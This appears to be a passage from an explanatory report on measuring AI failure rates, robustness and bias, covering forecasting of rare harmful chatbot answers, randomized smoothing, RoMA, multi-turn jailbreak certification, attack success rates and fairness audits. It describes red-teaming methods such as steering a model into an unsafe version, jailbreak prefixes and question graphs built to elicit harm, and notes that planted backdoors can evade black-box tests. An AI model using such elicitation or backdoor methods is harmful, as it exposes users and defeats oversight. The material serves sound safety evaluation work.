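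This reduced the number of runs by up to a hundredfold on programs whose failures are confined to a small region. The tool works on ordinary programs with a known input distribution. Nobody can prove that most prompts to a chatbot are safe, so researchers have looked for other ways to learn more from each trial.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A tester who tries two harmful requests once each will probably see two refusals, even if one request gets a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of queries and extrapolate to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

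The extrapolation relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about 4 times in 10,000.

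Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). If the pattern holds, the highest scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some forecasts were much further off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because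 they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In most of these tests, the researchers took the shortcut of computing the exact probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, without generating any text. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

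The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who change their approach after seeing the model's replies would break that assumption. It also assumes that the ten riskiest test queries already show the pattern that even riskier ones will follow. The largest forecast that Jones and colleagues checked covered 500,000 queries, whereas widely used models receive billions a day. The forecasts also have no confidence intervals.

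### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues found a way to measure how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer that takes less computation. To show why this matters, they first sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

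| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and the right-hand column is very sensitive to its mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one flag for 63 percent of requests.

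To avoid generating 10,000 answers per request, the researchers used importance sampling, an established method for studying rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity while it ran, took answers from that version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

(probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

The average weight, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. Suppose the original model gives them once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives them half the time. If every harmful answer is 5,000 times more likely under the unsafe version, each gets a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 answers sampled from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the average weight will be about 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the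 original model's rate. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would probably have found no harmful ones.

The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But this comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because direct sampling is imprecise when harmful answers are rare (ten in 10,000 gives a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.05 to 0.18 percent), and the researchers left out requests for which it found none. The method could also miss a type of harmful answer that the original model sometimes gives but the unsafe version almost never does.

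Small changes in wording had a large effect on the probability of a harmful answer. The researchers used another model to rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated probability of about 1 in 8 million of producing a harmful answer, but its riskiest rewrite had a probability of 28 percent. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be badly wrong for another wording of the same request.

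Estimates for many queries are more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. But they divided the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could fall into both groups. This makes the task easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests. They also tested only single questions, with models that don't reason at length before answering. The method adjusts a model's internal activity, so an outside auditor can't use it on a model available only over the internet.

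## How is robustness measured when it cannot be proved?

A failure rate measures how often a system fails on inputs from a stated distribution, but an attacker can choose any input. If one in a million altered versions of an image fools a network, random camera noise will produce such a version about once in a million photographs, while an attacker who finds one can submit it every time.

A toy classifier shows how large this gap can be. Suppose it decides whether a small image shows a cat by adding some of the image's 3,072 color values and subtracting the rest, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For one image the total is 264. Random noise moves each color value one step up or down with equal probability. Most changes cancel out, so the total typically moves by about 55, the square root of 3,072. It falls by 264 or more about one time in a million.

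An attacker who knows the signs can make every change lower the total. Changing 264 of the values by one step each is then enough, and changing all the values by one step would lower the total by 3,072. The gap is even wider for larger images, because the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of the number of values.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to get a guarantee against attackers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its best-known form in 2019. Their program makes many copies of an image and adds noise to every color value in each copy. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The program then runs the network on each copy and returns the class the network predicts most often.

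Suppose 930 of 1,000 noisy copies get the answer "cat". The true share could be lower, so the tester computes a lower confidence bound p with the Clopper-Pearson method. At 99.9 percent confidence, p is about 0.90. A theorem then gives the certified radius:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 it gives 1.28, because 90 percent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No change to the image smaller than 0.64 can alter the winning class, even if the attacker knows every weight in the network. (The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

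The theorem works because moving the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. The attacker wants to push as many copies as possible out of the region where the network answers "cat". In the worst case for the defender, that region has a flat edge at right angles to the push. A push of size r then leaves "cat" with this share of the votes:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the ordinary normal function. A push of 0.3 would leave 75 percent of the votes, and a push of 0.64 would leave 50 percent. With a region of any other shape, "cat" keeps at least as many.

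Each certificate applies a theorem to an estimate from a sample. The theorem is always true, but p is estimated from 1,000 random votes and has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being too high. Among 10,000 certified images, up to about ten certificates could rely on a p that is too high. The radius grows only slowly with more votes. It is 1.91 with 100,000 unanimous votes and 2.17 with a million.

The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, not to the original network, so a company that wants it has to run the network many times for every answer. The radius can also be small. In an image with 3,072 color values, a radius of 0.64 allows every value to change by nearly three steps out of 255. With 150,528 values, the input size of VGGNet16, it allows less than half a step.

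In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent in 2022 by first cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. Smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it can handle networks that are too large for exact verification. It suits text less well, because there is no way to add a little normal noise to a word. Variants for text delete or replace words at random, and their guarantees cover only a limited number of such edits.

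### Estimating rare failures with RoMA

Other methods estimate how often random disturbances, rather than attackers, cause a failure. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) addresses disturbances such as scratches on a camera lens and communication faults. When failures are rare, counting them would take too many samples, so the method also uses successful trials, recording how close each came to failing.

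Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose the method as a basis for regulating AI. It works like this:

1. Make a set of randomly altered copies of one image, such as 1,000, with no color value changing by more than ε.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, rescale them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and test again. If they fail again, stop without a result.
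4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores, then work out how much of the normal curve lies above a chosen confidence threshold δ. That share is the estimated failure rate.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the network's confidence scores for wrong answers averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold for failure was 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so roughly 4 percent of altered copies should exceed it. Levy and Katz don't count wrong answers below the threshold as failures because, they argue, a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low.

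Levy and Katz applied this method to a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The average failure rate was 2.9 percent for cats and 0.6 percent for trucks, so a single figure for the whole network would have hidden a large difference.

The estimates depend heavily on the confidence scores being normally distributed. Fewer than 13 percent of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before any rescaling. With rescaling, the method gave a result for 82 percent of cases in one experiment and 90 percent in another. Passing the test for normality shows only that the test found no clear departure from a normal curve, so it does not guarantee sound results, although Levy and Katz argue that it does. Confidence scores can't exceed 1, whereas a normal curve has no upper limit, so the fit can only be approximate.

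This may not matter much for a failure rate of 4 percent, which 1,000 samples could check directly. For a rate of one in a billion, the estimate depends on a part of the curve where there are no samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe system.

Randomized smoothing requires only that the added noise be normally distributed, which the tester can ensure because the tester generates the noise. It doesn't require normally distributed confidence scores, although Levy and Katz also list it among the methods that assume them.

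Levy and Perl say that RoMA covers only internal failures, not hostile attacks. The toy classifier above would get an excellent score for its cat image, although an attacker could fool it every time.

### From one image to a category

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method to a category such as "airplane", because a score for one image doesn't describe a whole network. The tool samples images from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this average is likely to be from its true value. The inequality requires each score to lie within a known range.

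Researchers tested a network with about 800,000 parameters on 100 images from each of ten categories. The scores ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for airplanes, although the airplane images all showed one model, the Airbus A320-200. The chance of an error larger than 5 percentage points was at most 0.16 percent in any category.

An error of 5 points is large here. The airplane score implies a failure rate of 0.09 percent, so the true rate could be more than 50 times higher and still be within the tolerance. The airplane and cat scores differ by only 0.39 points.

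Even the 0.16 percent depends on an assumption about the range of the scores. Each score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and with that range Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful limit for 100 images. Levy and colleagues used a much narrower range, five standard deviations on either side, which they estimated from the same scores.

Levy and Perl suggest using the same inequality to plan tests for a limit of one failure in a billion. With scores between 0 and 1, 99 percent confidence and a margin of one in a billion, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images. An ordinary test with no failures would need 4.6 billion trials to support the same limit.

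### Comparing RoMA with exact counts

The best check on an estimate is the true answer. An algorithm called Exact Count finds the true failure rate of a small network by dividing its input region into parts where it always fails and parts where it never does. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 percent of the exact figures on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The experiment they cite doesn't show this. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, obtained these failure rates:

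| Network | Exact Count | RoMA |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic network 1 | 10.60% | 9.64% |
| Synthetic network 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% |
| Synthetic network 3 | 50.33% | 50.48% |
| Synthetic network 4 | 55.44% | 54.44% |
| Synthetic network 5 | 68.20% | 67.94% |
| Synthetic network 6 | 95.35% | 95.41% |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | No result after 24 hours | 0.82% to 2.79% |

RoMA and Exact Count agreed to within one percentage point on the six small synthetic networks. On all five ACAS Xu networks, RoMA took less than 16 minutes each but Exact Count ran out of time, so RoMA's answers could not be checked against it. The verifiers in the annual competition solve ACAS Xu problems quickly, but they only have to determine whether a failure exists, not what share of inputs fail.

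The synthetic networks also failed on at least a tenth of their inputs. An error of one percentage point is small at those rates, but it is ten thousand times the failure rate of a system that is supposed to fail once in a million times. The experiment therefore doesn't check RoMA's accuracy on rare failures, which are the reason for using it.

Levy and colleagues also tried the method on two language models, both versions of BERT with 110 million parameters, that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. They did not test chatbots. In one test they replaced words with others of similar meaning. The scores followed a normal distribution for 82 percent of sentences with one version and 75 percent with the other.

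The assumption that scores follow a normal curve failed for typing errors. When the researchers replaced single characters, the scores weren't normal even after rescaling. There are few enough single-character errors that they could test every one. Both models kept the right answer about 94 percent of the time, and estimates from a sample of 500 sentences were within 0.2 points of the full results. This is good evidence that sampling works when failures are fairly common, but it doesn't justify using the normal curve to estimate rare ones.

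### Certifying a distribution of prompts

Users of a chatbot can change far more than single characters. Levy and Perl cite a study in which small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. One way to measure robustness to such changes is to define a distribution of prompts, test the model on a random sample from it and compute a confidence interval for the result.

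*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for measuring robustness. The tester starts with a graph, a set of items with links between related ones, and writes a short program that picks items at random and turns them into a prompt. The model answers, and a judge, either a simple rule or another model, marks the answer acceptable or unacceptable. Lumos repeats this with new random picks and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of an acceptable answer. To keep the trials independent, neither the judge nor any other tool may carry information from one trial to the next.

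One experiment tested two open models that can read images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes. Each interval below is a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of correct answers in 200 scenes.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
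| Does the vehicle need to stop? | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a named object block the way? | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a named object block the way? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Qwen2-VL's results for right turns differ between clear weather and rain by more than chance can explain. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety risk. But the road was always clear in these scenes, so only "yes" was marked correct. In the failure they show, the model advised against turning because of poor visibility. That answer is wrong, but many passengers would prefer it to the opposite mistake. Extra caution in the rain might also explain why both models did better at deciding when to stop.

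LLaVA's results for stopping are more worrying. It was right less than a third of the time in clear weather, and in one scene its output described the road as clear when a barrier was directly ahead. These figures cover only simulated scenes, and nobody has shown that similar scenes occur equally often on real roads.

### Whole conversations

A model that refuses a harmful question at first may answer a related one later in the conversation. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, therefore treat each conversation as one trial. They build a graph that links questions with similar meanings, all of which invite harmful answers. Each conversation takes its questions from a random path through the graph, and the model receives the whole conversation so far with each new question. A trial counts as a failure if any reply is harmful. In another version, the next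 question depends on whether the model refused the last one.

For the worst model, the certified lower bound on the risk was as high as 70 percent, meaning that at least 70 percent of conversations drawn in that way should contain a harmful reply, at the stated confidence. Ordinary users would see far fewer harmful replies, because their questions don't come from a graph designed to elicit harm. Another language model judged the replies, so its mistakes also affect the bound.

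Treating the conversation as the trial avoids a problem with guarantees for single replies. Suppose a model is at least 99 percent likely to reply safely at each turn, whatever came before. For a conversation of k turns, the guarantee is

0.99^k

which is 82 percent for 20 turns and 37 percent for 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness* tries to improve on this simple product. More precisely, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups similar states of a conversation together and models how the safety margin changes from turn to turn. In tests on six language models, the observed safety was higher than the certified bounds. That is what valid bounds should produce, although conversations outside the tests could still violate the assumptions behind them.

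### Proving that a failure is possible

For a single prompt, researchers can sometimes prove that the probability of a harmful answer is at least a certain value. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. If a branch starts with a token of probability 0.001 and continues with one of probability 0.02, the probability of reaching that point is 0.00002. If the answer is already harmful there, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the probability of a harmful answer is at least 0.00002.

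One program uses the model's internal activity to decide which branches of possible output to explore, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Choosing branches poorly can make the total too low but never too high, because every branch in the sum is a real possible output.

In one test on a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2 percent for the probability of one. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. In most of these tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list. The search gives only a minimum probability, so it can prove that a model isn't perfectly safe but can't show that the risk is low.

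### What an attack success rate measures

The share of attacks that succeed in red-teaming, called the attack success rate, depends heavily on how many attempts the attackers had. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10 percent after 10 attempts and 63 percent after 100. But the average rate for one attempt isn't enough to predict the rate for 100. Suppose half of the requests succeed 2 percent of the time and the other half never do. The average for one attempt is still 1 percent, but the rate after 100 attempts is 43 percent, and it can never go above 50. Real attackers can also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than this calculation suggests.

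Rates from different tests are hard to compare. Some are calculated per attempt and others per request, the distinction that mattered in Anthropic's results for Claude 2. One team may choose more difficult requests, use a stricter judge, or have more time and skill. Another may test the model without the extra filters in the version customers use. Attacks designed for one model may also work badly on another, which then looks safer than it is. A fair comparison needs the same requests, judge and budget for both models, and attackers who work equally hard to adapt their attacks to each.

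Even a carefully measured attack success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried. A better attacker could succeed more often, so the measured rate is a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve. Image classifiers can also have an upper limit, because a verifier can prove that some images withstand every attack of a given size. No comparable proof exists for a chatbot facing attackers who can write whatever they like.

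Testing is weakest when someone has tampered with the model before the testers receive it. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor (a secret way to change its answers) that no feasible black-box test can rule out.

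## How is bias measured, and how certain can the result be?

One harmful reply is enough to prove that an attack on a chatbot can work, but bias is harder to see in a single case. If a lender's program refuses a loan to a woman with a middling application, her file alone won't show whether the program treats women worse than men.

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness. Four of them come up constantly:

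| Criterion | What it requires of the loan program | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | It approves the same share of each group | Decisions and groups |
| Equalized odds | Among people who would repay, it approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default | Decisions, groups, and whether each applicant would repay |
| Calibration | Among people with the same score, the same share of each group repay | Scores, groups, and whether each applicant would repay |
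| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar decisions, whatever their group | The program itself |

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all compare rates in a population, so the same program can meet them in one town and not in another. Individual fairness requires the program to treat every possible pair of similar applicants similarly. A single pair that it doesn't treat similarly is enough to disprove individual fairness, and a proof can sometimes establish it.

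Equalized odds is also hard to measure in practice, because the lender finds out who repays only among the people it approves. It must either guess how many of the refused applicants would have repaid or lend to some of them as an experiment.

### Proving that a network treats similar people alike

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a tiny neural network that also takes the applicant's sex as an input:

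score = income − 2 × debt − ReLU(debt − income + 10 × s − 20)

Here s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the cutoff is still 20. Sex can change the score. With an income of 50 and a debt of 65, a man scores −80 and a woman −85. But it never changes the decision, and the proof needs only two cases:

1. If the debt is at most 10 more than the income, the ReLU outputs 0 for both sexes, so they get the same score.
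2. If the debt is more than 10 above the income, income − 2 × debt is already negative. The ReLU can only lower the score further, so the program refuses both.

*Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) automates this kind of argument. The tool divides the possible inputs into parts and, within each part, removes units of the network that it doesn't need to consider. A solver then either certifies that no two people who differ only in a protected characteristic get different decisions, or returns a counterexample. Biswas tried it on 25 real-world networks from four sources.

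A stricter version of individual fairness also covers people who are close but not identical. For chosen limits ε and δ, it requires that

whenever two people are within ε of each other, their scores differ by at most δ

*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) proves limits on how differently a network can treat any two possible people who count as similar. It turns the search for the similar pair treated most differently into an optimization problem, and a user can stop the computation early and still get a valid bound. Somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity, for example whether a career break makes two applicants less similar, and the proof doesn't establish whether that choice is right.

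Verifying a network does not make it fairer. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the developer has to change the network and try again. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) proposes a training method that produces certified networks from the start.

### The four-fifths rule

US employers have long measured demographic parity against a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact.

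Suppose a company selects 48 of 120 men and 30 of 100 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so their ratio is 0.75 and the company fails. If it had selected two more women, it would have passed.

As evidence about how the company's procedure treats men and women in general, 0.75 is only an estimate from 220 people. The usual way to find its uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

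√(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/48 − 1/120) = 0.189

Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by e^(1.96 × 0.189), which is 1.45, gives a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 1.09. The data are therefore compatible with a procedure that selects women at about half the rate of men, and also with one that slightly favors women.

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 120 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.52 to 1.09 |
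| 480 of 1,200 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.84 |
| 4,800 of 12,000 | 3,000 of 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

With 2,200 applicants, the interval rules out equal treatment but still includes the 0.8 threshold. At these selection rates, the company would need about 7,300 applicants for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

With only 220 applicants, both kinds of mistake are common. If men and women each have a 35 percent chance of selection, the women's ratio will still fall below 0.8 more than one time in ten. If the true ratio is 0.75, the company will still pass more than a third of the time.

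The ratio is less certain for small employers. An employer that selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.6, with an approximate interval from 0.19 to 1.86. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8. Under the guidelines, a large difference may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. A small employer can combine several years of data, but only if its procedure and its applicants haven't changed much.

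Large employers have the same trouble with subgroups. Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated*, a paper on fairness and the EU's AI Act, that discrimination may appear only where characteristics such as gender and age combine. If 20 of the 100 women belong to one ethnic group and the company selects 6 of them, the ratio of their selection rate to the men's is again 0.75, but the interval runs from 0.37 to 1.52. The more subgroups an auditor examines, the more likely it is that at least one ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance. Comparing each subgroup with the most successful group makes this even more likely, because part of that group's lead may be due to chance.

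The rule's legal future is in doubt. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected a final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but that no final rule had appeared.

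Employers would still have reasons to calculate the ratio. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers can be liable for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group, whether or not the guidelines remain in effect.

### Why the criteria conflict

A lender usually can't satisfy every group fairness criterion at once. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved versions of this result in 2016 and 2017.

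Suppose a program reviews loan applications from two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 would repay a loan, and in group B, 20 would. These shares are the groups' base rates. If the program approves 80 percent of the people in each group who would repay, it approves 40 of them in A and 16 in B. Suppose approvals are also equally reliable, so that 80 percent of approved borrowers in each group repay. (This is the counterpart of calibration for a program that only approves or rejects.) The program must then approve 50 people in A, including 10 who default, and 20 people in B, including 4 who default.

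But 10 of A's 50 defaulters (20 percent) got a loan, compared with 4 of B's 80 (5 percent). Equalized odds therefore fails, because people who won't repay are four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

The general formula is

f = t × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

where p is the share of the group who would repay, t is the share of those people who get a loan, v is the share of approved borrowers who repay, and f is the share of defaulters who get a loan. If t and v are the same for both groups but p isn't, f has to differ. The formula allows a few exceptions, such as a lender that never approves anyone who would default. For scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the corresponding criteria are compatible only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

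The lender can repair any one criterion by changing its decisions for group B:

| Decisions for group B | Applicants approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approved borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals as reliable as in A | 20 | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Equalized odds with A | 32 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Demographic parity with A | 50 | 100% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Group A, for comparison | 50 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

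For demographic parity, the table assumes the lender finds all 20 people in B who would repay. Even then, 30 of its 50 loans in B go to people who default, which hurts the lender and probably the borrowers too.

The theorem is as certain as any in arithmetic, and more data won't get around it. But it doesn't determine which criterion the lender should give up. That choice depends on whether it is worse to refuse a reliable borrower or to lend to someone who will default, and on why the base rates differ. If group B repays less often because other lenders charge its members more, a score that is equally reliable for both groups may pass on an earlier injustice.

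A company can also easily abuse the freedom to choose a measure by picking whichever one makes its system look fair, a practice Meding describes as "fairness hacking". The best protection is to state the chosen measure, and the reasons for it, before seeing the results.

EU law doesn't settle the choice with a single ratio either. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation, which is close to individual fairness. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group, but an organization can justify the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate means.

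### Changing only the group in a prompt

These criteria suit programs that make one kind of decision. A chatbot writes job references, explains diagnoses and tells stories, and most of its answers don't approve or reject anyone. Testers therefore often give it counterfactual prompts, which are identical except for the group they mention, and compare the answers. If changing "he" to "she" in a patient's history changes the recommended treatment for no medical reason, the model may be biased.

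Language models also change their answers for trivial reasons, which makes bias hard to measure. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1 percent. The difference is about seven questions, which could easily be due to chance.

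They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same number of words, because paraphrases that change more words also change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6 percent of its answers after the lightest paraphrases and 14 percent after the heaviest.

Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to gender and writing style in medical cases. Of 120 comparisons with paraphrases, only five were significant. All five involved adding expressive language for the smaller of two models, and none involved gender. The method can detect large effects, though. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers.

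It also found a real bias when the model Qwen3-32B classified people as professors or nurses from short biographies. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. But the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher after this swap than after a paraphrase, because the model strongly favored one answer for most biographies.

A high share of changed answers may only mean that the model is erratic, and a low share can still reflect bias if every change disadvantages the same group. A tester therefore needs to know which group the changes favor as well as how many answers changed.

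Yang and colleagues warn that the other results don't prove bias is absent. One medical dataset had only 100 cases, and paraphrasing a case can accidentally change its meaning. Both problems would make a real gender effect harder to detect.

### Confidence bounds on counterfactual bias

Testers can also choose a distribution of prompts and put a confidence bound on the result, as Lumos does for driving scenes. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, did this for bias. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models*.)

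Each certificate covers one set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a request to finish a sentence about a male or a female member of some profession. The program adds the same random prefix to each prompt, collects the replies, and uses an automated detector to check whether they treat the groups differently. It repeats this with 50 prefixes and computes a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

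These are the average bounds for Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, over 250 pairs of prompts about professions:

| Kind of prefix | Probability of unbiased replies |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 93 to 100% |
| Mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 90 to 99% |
| A known jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation | 73 to 89% |

The result for random tokens is the best possible with 50 trials, because even if none of the 50 shows bias, the lower bound on the rate of unbiased responses is only 93 percent.

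The detector matched people's judgments only 76 percent of the time, so its errors could easily be larger than the 7 points of sampling uncertainty. The certificates also cover only randomly drawn prefixes, not those a determined attacker might choose.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes another weakness of some older tests. They present a controversial statement and count any reply that mentions bias as biased, even if the model rejects the statement or warns that it may be biased. The paper instead offers a human-checked set of realistic, open-ended questions. The set keeps only questions that elicited bias well, so it is useful for comparing models but can't show how often ordinary users meet bias.

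The choice of questions explains much of the spread in published rates. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports a bias rate of 26 percent for counterfactual questions, with an interval from 20 to 31 percent. Those questions came from an adversarial dataset, and the graders differed significantly in how often they found bias. OpenAI reported in 2024 that when it changed only the user's name, fewer than 1 percent of the resulting differences in ChatGPT's answers reflected a harmful stereotype. That percentage is a share of the differences, not of all answers.

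The two figures don't contradict each other, and neither supports a general statement that chatbots are biased some fixed percentage of the time.

### What New York's bias audits have shown

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and post a summary of the results. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of them. Its main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, as in the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and employers may keep using a tool with a low one.

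Few audits are public. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posts no audit has no covered tool or is hiding a bad result.

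In nearly all the audits the researchers found, the reported ratios were above 0.8. This is only weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair. Employers with poor results have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so the published audits aren't a random sample.

An audit may also use data from the wrong population. Under the city's rules, an employer that has never used a tool can rely on data from other employers, and an auditor can use test data if there isn't enough historical data. A ratio of 0.9 at large companies across the country may be weak evidence about the ratio at a small firm in Queens. The rules don't require confidence intervals, and auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids very noisy ratios but leaves the smallest groups without a figure.

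*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and many companies considered their products exempt.

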